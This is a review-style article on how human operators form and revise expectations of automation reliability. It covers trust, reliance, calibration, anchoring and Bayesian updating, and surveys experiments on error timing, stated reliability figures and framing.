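# How operators form and revise expectations of automation reliability

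## Reliability, expectation, trust and reliance

Automation is technology that does part of a job by itself, such as gathering data, making decisions or controlling a process. Examples include autopilots, factory controllers, collision alarms and AI coding agents. Hardly any automation is right every time, so a person usually monitors it and decides how much of its work to check. That decision depends partly on the person's expectation, or belief about how often the system will be right. People form this expectation before they have much evidence and revise it as they watch the system work. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have run experiments on this since the 1980s, at first with simulated industrial plants and more recently with AI assistants.

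An operator might watch a screen that shows ships off a coast while an automated classifier labels each one (cargo vessel, fishing boat and so on). The operator accepts each label or replaces it. Over a long run, the classifier gets 75% of the labels right. Psychologists have used a task much like this to compare models of how people learn a system's accuracy. The example also helps clarify the vocabulary, which researchers use inconsistently.

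An operator is anyone who uses, checks or supervises an automated system and can overrule it. In supervisory control, the automation acts while the person monitors, plans and intervenes, as a pilot does with the autopilot engaged. The operator's job would be supervisory control if the classifier's labels went straight onto a shared chart and the operator stepped in only when something looked wrong. An operator who approves each label first is doing something closer to taking advice, and at least looks at every label, which a supervisor may not do.

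### Reliability

Reliability is the proportion of occasions on which the automation is correct, here 75%. It depends on the classifier and the conditions it works in, and the operator may be badly wrong about it. It is also an average. A classifier that is right about 95% of cargo vessels and 55% of small boats is 75% reliable overall if the two appear equally often.

A single reliability figure is even less informative for alarms, because they can go wrong in two ways. A detector that warns of hostile ships can miss a ship that is there or give a false alarm when there is none. *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) describes a trade-off between these errors. A detector that needs stronger evidence before it sounds will give fewer false alarms but more misses.

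How often an alarm is right also depends on how common hostile ships are. Let the detector catch 95% of hostile ships and give a false alarm for only 5% of harmless ones, which sounds excellent, and let 1 ship in 100 be hostile. Ten thousand ships then produce these counts:

| | Hostile ships | Harmless ships | All ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
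| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are genuine, about 16%. The chance that an alarm is genuine is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *h* is the hit rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *b* is the share of ships that are hostile (the base rate). If half of all ships were hostile, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be genuine.

When the detector stays silent, it is right 99.95% of the time, and its reliability over all ships is 95%. Five in six alarms are false because hostile ships are rare, so an operator who has heard "95% reliable" and then sees this many false alarms has not discovered a fault. Judging whether an expectation is accurate therefore requires knowing whether it is about the next alarm, the next silence or the next ship.

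### Expectation, perceived performance, trust and reliance

Expectation is the operator's belief about how well the automation will perform next. The most direct way to measure it is to ask the operator after each ship to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the next label is to be correct. An answer of 75 means a 75% chance, which a researcher can compare with how often the classifier's labels turn out to be correct.

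Perceived performance is how well the operator thinks the automation is doing or has done. Researchers usually measure it by asking the operator to rate the system's accuracy over the last stretch of work. It influences expectation, but the two can easily differ. For example, an operator who has just counted nine correct labels out of ten may expect only six of the next ten to be correct because fog is coming in. In *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) simulated an operator working with an automated scheduler and treated perceived performance, expected performance, trust and interventions as separate quantities.

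Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, found that some researchers had defined trust as an expectation, some as a willingness to act and some as the act itself. They defined it as the attitude that automation will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. To distinguish trust from related concepts, they used a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. For example, the ship-checker believes that the classifier will be right about three times in four (an expectation), feels comfortable depending on it (trust), plans to accept its labels tonight (an intention) and then accepts them (reliance).

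Expectation is only one source of trust in Lee and See's scheme. They sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does and how well), process (how it works and whether that method suits the situation), and purpose (what its designers built it for). This helps explain how an operator can trust a new system that has no track record.

Another definition of trust, at least as influential, treats it as an intention rather than an attitude. The organisational researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See object that a heavy workload or low self-confidence can change what people intend and do without changing how they feel about the machine, so a researcher who defines trust by intention or behaviour will count those effects as changes in trust. The disagreement also affects how trust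 is measured. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) points out that many questionnaires mix items about attitude with items about intention.

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, found thirty measures of trust. The most popular published questionnaire is a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues (2000), which covers distrust (such as whether the system is deceptive) as well as trust. Responses to it tend to be positive, and it is less sensitive to differences than some other measures. Researchers use scales they have written themselves even more often, and many of these consist of a single question such as "how much do you trust this system?". Some researchers ask people to rate the system's accuracy and treat the rating as a measure of trust. Kohn and colleagues warn against using such ratings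 alone, and by the definitions above they measure perceived performance rather than trust.

Reliance is the operator's behavior, such as accepting a label, leaving the automation in charge or not checking its work. Software can measure it by logging the share of recommendations the operator accepts and how often they take over or double-check. Some authors use the word more narrowly. Mayer and colleagues use "reliance" only for what people do while an alarm is silent, and call following an alarm "compliance". For example, a driver relies on a collision warning by changing lanes without looking while it is quiet, and complies with it by pulling back when it sounds. The distinction matters for alarms because the silences in the table above warrant far more confidence than the warnings. Researchers who study AI advice generally use "reliance" for any acceptance of the advice.

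Logs record every act without interrupting the work, but they do not record reasons. Stites and colleagues note that one person may accept a recommendation because the system seems trustworthy and another may accept it while thinking poorly of the system, and the log will look the same.

### Cases that pull the notions apart

An operator can expect low reliability from a system and still trust it. Suppose the ships are hard to tell apart, and an operator who gets 40% right working alone expects the classifier to get 55% right. That expectation is low, but the classifier still helps the operator towards their goal, so on Lee and See's definition the operator can reasonably trust it. A questionnaire might miss this trust if the operator is asked whether the system is reliable and truthfully says no.

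Reliance depends on how operators compare the automation with their own ability. In a 1994 study, John Lee and Neville Moray asked people running a simulated pasteurisation plant to rate their trust in the automatic controller and their self-confidence in manual control. People tended to use manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low, and the automatic controller when their self-confidence was low. Lee and See describe a 1997 study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew, who were more confident of finding their own way.

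If the numbers are reversed, the operator gets 90% right alone and knows that the classifier is 75% reliable. An operator who then ignores the classifier has an accurate expectation of its reliability and isn't obviously doing anything wrong, so it would be a mistake to infer under-trust from the log.

Ignoring the classifier may still waste useful information. Suppose ships come in only two kinds, and the operator's errors and the classifier's errors are independent. The two will agree on 70% of ships and be right on 96% of those. When they disagree, the operator will be right only 75% of the time. The operator should still keep their own answer in those cases, but they have good reason to look again.

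This operator must also estimate the 90% correctly. In a 1993 experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, which Lee and See describe, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, even though the system's performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs.

In the remaining case, the operator thinks poorly of the classifier but has forty ships on the screen and no time to check any of them, so they accept every label. The log shows complete reliance by an operator who would report very little trust on a questionnaire. Kohn and colleagues give workload as one reason not to infer trust from behaviour. People can also rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, a study of trust in AI and human answers (2026), were openly sceptical of AI but used it anyway. One comment was that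 AI is "terrible at math"; another was that it is the only option for somebody stuck at two in the morning. Lack of time can also prevent reliance. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between an operator's expectation and the automation's actual reliability. The classifier is 75% reliable, so an operator who estimates 75% is well calibrated, and one who estimates 90% is 15 points too high.

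Lee and See defined calibration slightly differently, as a match between *trust* and the automation's capabilities. That suits a theory of trust, but trust and reliability are measured on different scales, so a trust score of 5 out of 7 can't be subtracted from a reliability of 75%. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about lawyers' use of AI, defines calibration by confidence instead of trust: a lawyer is well calibrated when their confidence in a tool matches what the tool can do.

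Over-trust and under-trust are still useful words for the attitude. An over-trusting operator is more willing to depend on the automation than its capabilities justify, and an under-trusting operator is less willing. Lee and See's examples of the resulting behaviour include the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. For under-trust, they describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost some of the benefit. But such behaviour is evidence of over-trust or under-trust only once other explanations have been ruled out, as the example of the overloaded ship-checker shows.

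An expectation can be right on average and still be a poor guide. Lee and See use the term low resolution for trust that changes little when the automation's capability changes a lot. An operator with low resolution might give nearly the same trust rating to a classifier that is right 55% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time. An operator with low specificity judges the whole system alike although its parts differ, or does not adjust when conditions change. Someone who expects 75% accuracy for every ship is correct overall, but 20 points too low for cargo vessels and 20 points too high for small boats.

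### Why a correct expectation does not guarantee correct reliance

Three hypothetical operators each handle 100 labels and correctly expect 75% of them to be right. Anna accepts everything, including the 25 wrong labels. Ben reasons that he should accept 75% of the labels, so he picks 75 more or less at random. On average, he accepts 56 correct labels and 19 wrong ones, and rejects 19 correct ones. Carla has noticed that most of the errors involve small boats, so she checks those labels closely. She accepts 70 of the 75 correct labels and rejects 20 of the 25 wrong ones.

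*From Process to Evidence* scores reliance with two rates, the share of correct output that people accept and the share of incorrect output that they catch. Anna scores 100% and 0%, Ben 75% and 25%, and Carla 93% and 80%. Ben's overall acceptance rate matches the classifier's reliability exactly, but he accepts incorrect labels as often as correct ones. An operator can predict the overall reliability without knowing which labels are wrong.

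Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice that tried to measure this ability to discriminate. Accepting incorrect advice is usually called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Simple counts of either don't show whether the advice had any effect, since a person who agrees with correct advice may have reached the same answer independently. Ten of the 22 studies therefore used a newer pair of measures, which require participants to answer before they see the advice. The first is how often people who started out wrong switched when the advice was right, and the second is how often people who started out right kept their answer when the advice was wrong.

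These measures are better evidence of judgment, but they suit advice-taking more than supervisory control, which is meant to spare the operator from doing every task first. Twenty of the 22 studies also used novices, so their results may be weak evidence about trained operators.

Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust scores do not show whether reliance is appropriate, partly because people can report high trust in a system that merely tends to agree with them. Researchers also commonly use reliance to measure trust. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the advice. A report that a display "improved trust calibration" may therefore mean only that people's acceptance of advice changed in the desired direction, without showing what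 they expected or felt.

Whether an operator should check a label also depends on how long it takes to check labels and correct errors. Suppose checking a label takes one minute and always reveals the right answer. If a wrong label takes ten minutes to correct, leaving a label from the 75% classifier unchecked loses 2.5 minutes on average, so the operator should check. If a wrong label takes two minutes to correct, the average loss is only half a minute, so the operator should not check, even though the expected reliability is the same.

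## Anchoring and adjustment

According to one influential theory, people with little evidence start from whatever value is at hand, called an anchor, and adjust it as they learn more, but usually not far enough. If the theory applies to automation, a system's first few successes or failures could distort an operator's expectation of its reliability long after better evidence has come in.

### The wheel of fortune

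The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman set out the theory in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In their best-known experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 from the wheel and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

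People can also supply their own anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which is larger when the sequence begins with 8. An operator who judges a classifier by its first few labels similarly starts from a partial result, which contains some real information, unlike a number from a wheel.

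### Why anchors have an effect

In Tversky and Kahneman's account, people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon, perhaps at the first value that seems plausible. In 1997, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed instead that considering an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. People asked whether African countries make up 65% of the UN's members, for example, may think of how many countries Africa has. Their later estimate draws on those facts, so the anchor can influence it without any adjustment.

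The two explanations make different predictions about effort. If people stop adjusting too soon, money, warnings or extra time should shrink the effect, but thinking harder won't help much if the anchor has already skewed the evidence that comes to mind. Payments did not reduce the effect in the wheel experiment, which fits the second explanation. So does an experiment that Mussweiler and Strack published in 2000, in which people who had compared the average price of a car with a high anchor were quicker to recognise the names of expensive makes.

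Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found that people adjust from anchors they produce themselves. Americans asked when George Washington became president tend to start from 1776 and work upwards, and payments and warnings led people to move further from such anchors. Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson reported in 2010 that payments also help with anchors supplied by an experimenter, provided people know which way to adjust. Insufficient adjustment and biased recall probably both occur. If an operator with a mistaken first impression stopped adjusting too soon, more time might be enough to correct it. If the impression has biased what they remember, they may need to see the cases that contradict it again.

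### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) turned anchoring into a model of how people handle evidence that arrives piece by piece. Each new belief is the old one plus an adjustment:

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ[*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

Here *S*ₖ is the strength of the belief, from 0 to 1, after *k* pieces of evidence. The previous belief, *S*ₖ₋₁, is the anchor. The person's reading of the latest piece of evidence is *s*(*x*ₖ), *R* is the reference point they compare it with, and *w*ₖ is the weight they give the evidence.

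The reference point depends on whether a person is testing a claim or estimating a quantity. Someone testing a claim, such as "this classifier is good enough to leave alone", scores each piece of evidence from −1 to +1 and compares it with zero, so favourable evidence always strengthens the belief. Someone estimating a quantity, such as the percentage of correct labels, compares the evidence with their current estimate, so a batch of labels that is 70% correct lowers an expectation of 80%, even though most of the labels were right.

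The weight given to new evidence depends on the current belief, *S*ₖ₋₁. It is α*S*ₖ₋₁ for unfavourable evidence and β(1 − *S*ₖ₋₁) for favourable evidence, where α and β are the person's sensitivity to each kind. A strong belief therefore falls more than a weak one after unfavourable evidence and rises less after favourable evidence.

Suppose an operator is undecided about whether the classifier is good enough to leave alone (*S*₀ = 0.5) and is fully sensitive to both positive and negative evidence (α = β = 1). They score a good batch of labels at +0.6 and a bad batch at −0.6. If the good batch comes first, their belief rises by 0.5 × 0.6 to 0.80, then falls by 0.8 × 0.6 to 0.32.

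| Order | Start | After one batch | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Bad, then good | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The same evidence leaves the operator doubtful in one order and fairly confident in the other. An operator who followed Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising beliefs, could also go from 0.50 to 0.80 after the good batch, but an equally strong bad batch would then bring them back to exactly 0.50. They would also end at 0.50 if the bad batch came first.

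This example shows a recency effect, in which the latest evidence counts for more. It occurs because each batch moves the belief toward the level where the opposite kind of evidence has the most effect. If both batches had been good, their order would not have mattered, because each closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the belief and 1.

The model can also produce primacy, in which early evidence counts for more. Hogarth and Einhorn argued that people who give a single answer at the end often let the first items set the anchor, lump the rest together and make one adjustment. Complex items are hard to hold in mind, so people tend to update as they go even if nobody asks for an answer until the end. In a long series, later items get less and less attention. For mixed evidence, this gives the following predictions:

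| Evidence | One answer at the end | An answer after each item |
|---|---|---|
| Short series (up to about 12), simple items | Primacy | Recency |
| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series (about 17 or more) | Towards primacy | Towards primacy |

Supervisory control doesn't fit neatly into this table because operators act on one output after another, perhaps hundreds in a shift, but rarely state what they expect.

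### Anchors and reasonable priors

Bayesian models also use a starting value, called a prior. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes the usual way to represent a prior, as a tally of imagined past successes and failures. If an operator initially expects a proportion *p* of labels to be correct, and that belief carries the same weight as *m* past observations, then after seeing *n* labels, *c* of them correct, the operator should expect a proportion (*mp* + *c*) / (*m* + *n*) to be correct.

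Suppose one operator initially expects automation to be correct 90% of the time and another expects 50%, each with a prior worth 20 observations. After both see 20 labels, 12 of them correct, they should expect 75% and 55%. They still disagree by 20 points, though neither has reasoned badly. After 200 labels, 120 of them correct, they should expect about 63% and 59%. The starting value matters early on and fades with evidence. Anchoring would produce the same pattern, so finding that first impressions matter does not show that operators are biased.

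An uninformative number should affect an anchored operator but not a Bayesian one, which made the wheel a good choice. An accuracy figure, however, is informative. In an experiment on AI advice in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), the researchers tried to "induce anchoring bias" by telling participants that the AI was 85% accurate and choosing practice trials on which it was. Its accuracy on the later test was 66.5%. Participants who kept expecting 85% were using a relevant figure that the practice trials had confirmed, so calling it an anchor seems unfair to them. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins also questions whether following the advice itself counts as anchoring. He cites an argument by Griffiths and colleagues (2015) that adjusting only part of the way can be the best strategy once the effort of thinking is taken into account.

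Another sign of anchoring is that an operator's estimate of reliability depends on the order of the automation's outputs. If reliability is fixed, a Bayesian operator needs only the numbers of correct and incorrect outputs. But reliability often isn't fixed, and an operator who suspects that an update or a change in the weather has altered the system has good reason to give recent outputs more weight. This recency effect may therefore be sensible. A primacy effect, in which early outputs get more weight, is harder to defend if the operator saw all of the evidence equally clearly.

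An anchored operator also adjusts too little for the stated strength of their prior. The operator who began at 90%, and said this estimate was worth 20 observations, should drop to 75% after seeing 12 correct labels out of 20. If they drop only to 85%, they have made a third of the adjustment they should have made. But 85% would be exactly right for a prior worth 100 observations, so a researcher who never asks about strength can't tell anchoring from well-founded confidence. The same problem complicates a study by Biswas and colleagues, in which 240 people used a simulated AI assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and revised their expectations at about half the Bayesian rate. People whose priors were worth roughly twice as many observations as the benchmark allowed for would have produced much the same result.

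### Early and late errors

Experiments on early experience with automation have mostly tested whether the order of successes and errors affects what people believe about it. In the cleanest design, everyone sees the same successes and errors, only the order varies, and researchers compare people's beliefs at the end.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, used a design close to this one. Participants decided whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules, with help from a real AI model that searched cooking videos for actions and ingredients. Four rules involved things the model recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. Of the 110 students in the analysis, about half saw the model's strengths first and the rest saw its weaknesses first. Half of all the students also saw explanations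 of the model's answers.

Students who saw the model's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules. Nourani and colleagues think these students relied more on what they saw for themselves. But they also underestimated the model's accuracy on the items it was good at, and were less sure of those estimates. This looks like a primacy effect, which is notable because these students had seen the strong items most recently. Estimates for the weak items did not differ by order. Explanations did not remove the order effect, and they made students more confident in predicting the model's answers but no more accurate.

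Research with a simulated farm vehicle found the opposite pattern. In *Understanding reliance on automation*, Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues (2014) had sixty younger and sixty older adults operate a virtual combine harvester with an imperfect obstacle detector. In the dissertation behind this work, *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) spread the detector's errors over the whole session or confined them to the first or second half. The more recent the errors, the lower people rated the detector's reliability and their trust in it.

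A more recent experiment also leans towards recency, though less firmly than its authors suggest. In September 2024, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to check an AI classifier's labels on 14 images, in the role of a military operator or a social media moderator. Most participants saw one false alarm, either minor or severe, and learned the correct answer after every image. They rated their trust once, at the end, on a five-point scale:

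| Position of the error | Severe error | Minor error |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| Random position | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| No error | 3.40 | 3.26 |

Timing made almost no difference to trust for minor errors, but for severe ones, trust was 0.26 points lower when the error came last. Freel and colleagues conclude that late, severe errors do the most damage. However, the significant pairwise differences they list are between severe late errors and either minor errors or no error, and none is between a severe error on the last image and one on the first. When they left out the people who saw no error, timing still had an overall effect (*p* = .047), but the evidence that this effect depended on severity weakened (*p* = .08).

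A study of about the same size found an even smaller effect. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, showed 359 people 40 blurred photographs in which a fictional AI model had drawn a box around a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm each box or move it. The model was 60% accurate overall for everyone, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed level for the third. At the end, the three groups' average ratings of its accuracy and trustworthiness were almost the same, at 3.06, 3.13 and 3.11 on a seven-point scale.

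Pesenti and colleagues found what they interpret as a small primacy effect in behaviour. On difficult photographs with a wrong box, people who had the bad half first agreed with the model slightly less (their boxes overlapped with its boxes by 19% on average, against 24% in the other groups). But this group saw 12 of its 16 wrong boxes in the first half, before seeing the model get much right. A Bayesian operator would also have been warier at that stage, so the result can be explained without assuming that people gave extra weight to early evidence.

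Other experiments measure how far reliance falls after an error, and early errors generally reduce it more than late ones. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports two experiments with a predictive algorithm in which an early error reduced reliance substantially and persistently, while a late one had a smaller, temporary effect. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people assessed 14 legal cases before and after receiving AI advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and soon recovered. Reliance fell only after early errors, and it also recovered.

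An operator with a reasonable prior would lower their expectation of reliability more after an early error than after a late one. For example, a Bayesian operator who initially expects 80% reliability, with a prior worth five observations, would lower their expectation by 12 points after an error on the second case but by less than 6 after an error on the twelfth, because by then the system has a longer record. After 14 cases with one error, they would expect 89% reliability regardless of when the error occurred. The persistent loss of reliance reported in *When Algorithms Err* is better evidence of anchoring, because a Bayesian operator's loss of reliance would shrink with each correct output.

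### What might explain the disagreement

Some of the conflict comes from comparing ratings with behaviour. The experiments that found late errors more damaging mostly used ratings, while those that found early errors more damaging mostly measured reliance. In a single experiment described in a 2025 student conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance, participants rated an AI adviser as more trustworthy when its error came early than when it came late, but followed its advice equally closely. When trust is measured may also matter. People who give a rating at the end of a session have just seen the late error, whereas reliance drops most when people have little experience with the automation.

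Hogarth and Einhorn's distinction between response methods has limited explanatory power. Freel and colleagues asked for one rating after a fairly short series of simple images. The model suggests primacy for this design, but the results lean toward recency. The model can accommodate this because participants judged every image and saw the answer, so they may have updated their expectations throughout. That makes it hard to say in advance what the model predicts for any operator who acts on each output. None of these experiments tested the distinction directly by asking some participants for a rating after every output and others for a single rating at the end.

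Differences between the tasks probably matter too. In *When Algorithms Err*, timing stopped mattering once users had more control over how they used the predictions. This fits the face-box study, where participants could correct every box. It doesn't fit the cooking study, where the order still mattered even though students could watch any video for themselves. Pesenti and colleagues point out that the students chose what to inspect, while participants in their own study all saw the same photographs. A bad first impression can last if it changes what people look at next, and the students who saw weaknesses first reported using the explanations less. However, they ran as many searches as the others, so this is only a partial explanation. Robot studies also conflict. Freel and colleagues cite one in which failures at the end of a task reduced trust the most and another in which severe errors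 did more harm at the start.

A second experiment by Pesenti and colleagues offers some evidence that people treat early experience as a prior. They gave 354 people a first session with a model that was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate, then said that they were updating it. In the second session, all three groups saw the same photographs with a model that was 60% accurate, and they agreed with it and rated it about equally. If people had anchored on the first session, those who had used a more accurate model should have rated the second one higher. People with a sensible prior would discount the earlier record because the model had changed. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, participants moved to a new task with the same assistant and were not told of any change to it. For every 10 points higher they had rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their expectation at the start of the next was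 3 to 4 points higher.

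## What sets the first expectation

Operators usually have some idea of how reliable a system will be (in Bayesian terms, a prior) before they see it do anything. This may come from a manual, a salesperson or a colleague, from beliefs about machines in general, from the operator's own disposition, or from experience with other systems. Many of the experiments focus on what operators hear about a system because that is the easiest source to manipulate.

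### A stated figure

*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (Barg-Walkow and Rogers, 2015) reports the most direct test. Participants did two tasks at once, with help from automation that was 75% reliable. The researchers told some of them that it was 60% reliable, others 75% and others 90%. One experiment ran over two days and another over four.

Before using the automation, participants expected roughly the reliability figure they had heard. In both experiments, those who had heard 60% rated the automation's performance below its true level until the end, while the ratings of those who had heard 90% did not differ from the true level after the first day. But the groups differed little in how often they followed the automation's alerts or relied on it when it gave no alert, and their use generally held steady or rose with experience.

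### Why the low figure lasted

Both misinformed groups started with expectations 15 points from the true reliability, but only one group's expectations reached it. Slow learning alone can't explain this difference, because in the Bayesian tally model from the previous section, two operators with equally strong priors would close the same share of the gap after the same evidence.

The overinformed group may have learned faster because a claim of 90% reliability is easier to disprove than a claim of 60%. An operator who expects 90% reliability expects 10 errors in 100 outputs but sees about 25. An operator who expects 60% expects 40 errors and also sees about 25. If operators simply compared the stated figure with the true one, the evidence would on average favour the truth by 20 to 1 after about 32 outputs for the 90% claim and about 60 for the 60% claim. However, four days of work should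 have been enough to disprove either claim.

A lasting difference makes more sense if people also tend to underrate imperfect automation, which *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) describes as a common finding. Suppose that experience removes half of the initial 15-point error, and that everyone also rates the automation 7 points too low because its errors stand out. People who heard 90% would then end up at 75.5%, almost exactly right, and people who heard 60% would end up at 60.5%. On this account, the group that heard 90% was accurate because two mistakes in judgment cancelled out. If so, people who hear the true figure of 75% should also end up too low, at 68% in this example.

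Selective attention may help make low expectations harder to revise than high ones. Mayer and colleagues review social psychology research that found people notice and remember information that fits their expectations. This tendency alone would preserve high expectations as well as low ones. But if errors attract attention whatever people expect, operators who expect high reliability can't easily overlook them, though those who expect low reliability can still easily overlook successes.

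The finding about use is less puzzling, because an operator with a second task may benefit from the automation whether it is right 65% or 75% of the time. A 10-point difference in belief therefore need not change what they do.

### Descriptions without figures

Operators often hear only that a product is well proven, or that it is a prototype. In the first of three studies in their 2009 report, Mayer and colleagues asked 53 students how often automated systems in general perform as intended, and the average answer was about 89%. About ten minutes later, the students heard a description of a fictional warehouse management system. In one version, the manufacturer had been in the field since 1975, had tested the system and expected no errors. In the other, the manufacturer had started in 2000, and the system was an untested prototype that would probably perform "at a low level with some performance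 errors".

Students expected the well-proven system to be right 95% of the time and the prototype 72% of the time. Their answers varied far more for the prototype, with a standard deviation of 20 points compared with 4 for the well-proven system. Presumably people disagree about what "a low level" means, and would have disagreed less if they had been given a percentage.

In the second study, students operated a simulated tractor with a 90% reliable obstacle detector, which they could check by holding down a key to see the field ahead. Those who had heard a favourable description of the detector checked it about 2 times in half an hour, while those who had heard an unfavourable one checked 31 times. A third group, which checked 33 times, had heard the sort of instructions researchers often give, that the system was very reliable but could give false alarms or miss obstacles. This evidence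 is weak because a simulator fault and the exclusion of two very frequent checkers left only 13 students in the analysis.

*Don't Let Me Down* (Mayer, Fisk and colleagues, 2006) had already described a very similar experiment, possibly the same one. People with high expectations again relied more on the detector, and relied on it too much. People with neutral expectations began to adapt to the type of error the detector made, but those with high or low expectations did not. A strong first expectation in either direction may therefore make it harder to learn how a system fails.

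The third study was much larger, with 60 younger adults (average age 21) and 60 older adults (average age 71). They played a warehouse manager who matched barcodes while an automated system watched trucks being loaded and signalled when each one was full. They could look inside a truck, but doing so hid the barcodes. The system's errors were either all false alarms or all missed full trucks. The system was 90% reliable for three blocks of 40 trucks, each lasting about 20 minutes, and 60% reliable for a fourth block.

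During the first block, younger adults depended on the system 58% of the time if they had heard the favourable description, 41% if they had heard the unfavourable one, and 35% if they had received the standard instructions. After that, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Mayer and colleagues conclude that the effect of expectations had disappeared, but this may be too strong. In the second block, younger adults with high expectations still followed 62% of the alarms, against 47% for those with low expectations, and a group of 20 people is too small to rule out a real difference of that size. Among older adults, the favourable and unfavourable descriptions led to similar behaviour even in the first block.

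Meanwhile, the type of error mattered more and more. These are the percentages of alarms that younger adults followed:

| Block | System reliability | System that gave false alarms | System that missed full trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 47% | 68% |
| 2 | 90% | 39% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% | 72% |
| 4 | 60% | 34% | 79% |

Participants were learning whether some of their system's alarms were false, but they did not learn the equivalent about its silence. A system whose only errors are false alarms is always right when it is silent, yet in the first block younger adults relied on its silence just 32% of the time, about as often as on the silence of the system that missed full trucks (31%). No significant difference appeared later either. Experience may therefore correct an operator's expectation of alarms while barely changing their expectation of silence.

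People who heard the standard instructions expected about as much from the system as people who heard the favourable description, but depended on it much less. Mayer and colleagues suggest that explaining the possible errors made people better at recognising them, and so led them to underestimate the system. They warn that such information can reduce dependence inappropriately. But checking alarms was probably often sensible under the scoring rules. Participants who dispatched a truck too early lost 200 points and missed the 100 points for a full one. About one alarm in ten was false, so following an alarm without checking it lost 30 points on average. Younger adults earned 10 points for each barcode they matched and had up to seven seconds to match it, so a quick look inside the truck would usually have lost them less than 30 points.

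Labels can have a similar effect to descriptions. Mayer and colleagues recount a 2007 experiment by Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann in which people searched X-ray images of luggage for weapons with help from an aid labelled "expert" or "novice". When the aid was 70% reliable, people relied more on the "expert" at first, but relied on it less as it made errors. When it was 90% reliable, the label made no difference. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) quotes Sanjukta Das Smith, a University at Buffalo researcher, as saying that users forgive small mistakes more readily when someone has presented the AI as competent. After a major mistake, though, trust falls sharply however positive the presentation was.

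### The same fact in different words

The descriptions in those experiments made different claims, whereas framing, in the strict sense, changes only the wording. For example, a manual could describe an aid as right 80% of the time or wrong 20% of the time. The two statements are equivalent, so a consistent operator would form the same expectation from both.

In a 2005 conference paper, Frank Lacson, Douglas Wiegmann and Poornima Madhavan examined how two kinds of framing affect reliance on automation and compliance with it. Attribute framing describes a feature favourably or unfavourably, as in the 80% and 20% example. Goal framing stresses either what people gain by doing something or lose by not doing it. For example, a manual could say that following the aid will prevent accidents, or that ignoring it will cause them.

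A recent driving experiment found little effect of attribute framing. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, put 30 people in a simulated automated car that drove through fog towards a junction and advised them to brake or carry on. The advice was right 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group. Before each trip, a message described either the chance of success or the chance of failure, telling the 75% group, for example, that success was relatively likely or that failure was relatively unlikely. Trust averaged 3.47 out of 5 after the success wording and 3.56 after the failure wording, which was not a statistically significant difference. The wording also had no significant effect on perceived reliability or on how often people followed the advice. Actual reliability had a large effect, with average trust rising from 3.09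 in the 50% group to 4.05 in the 100% group.

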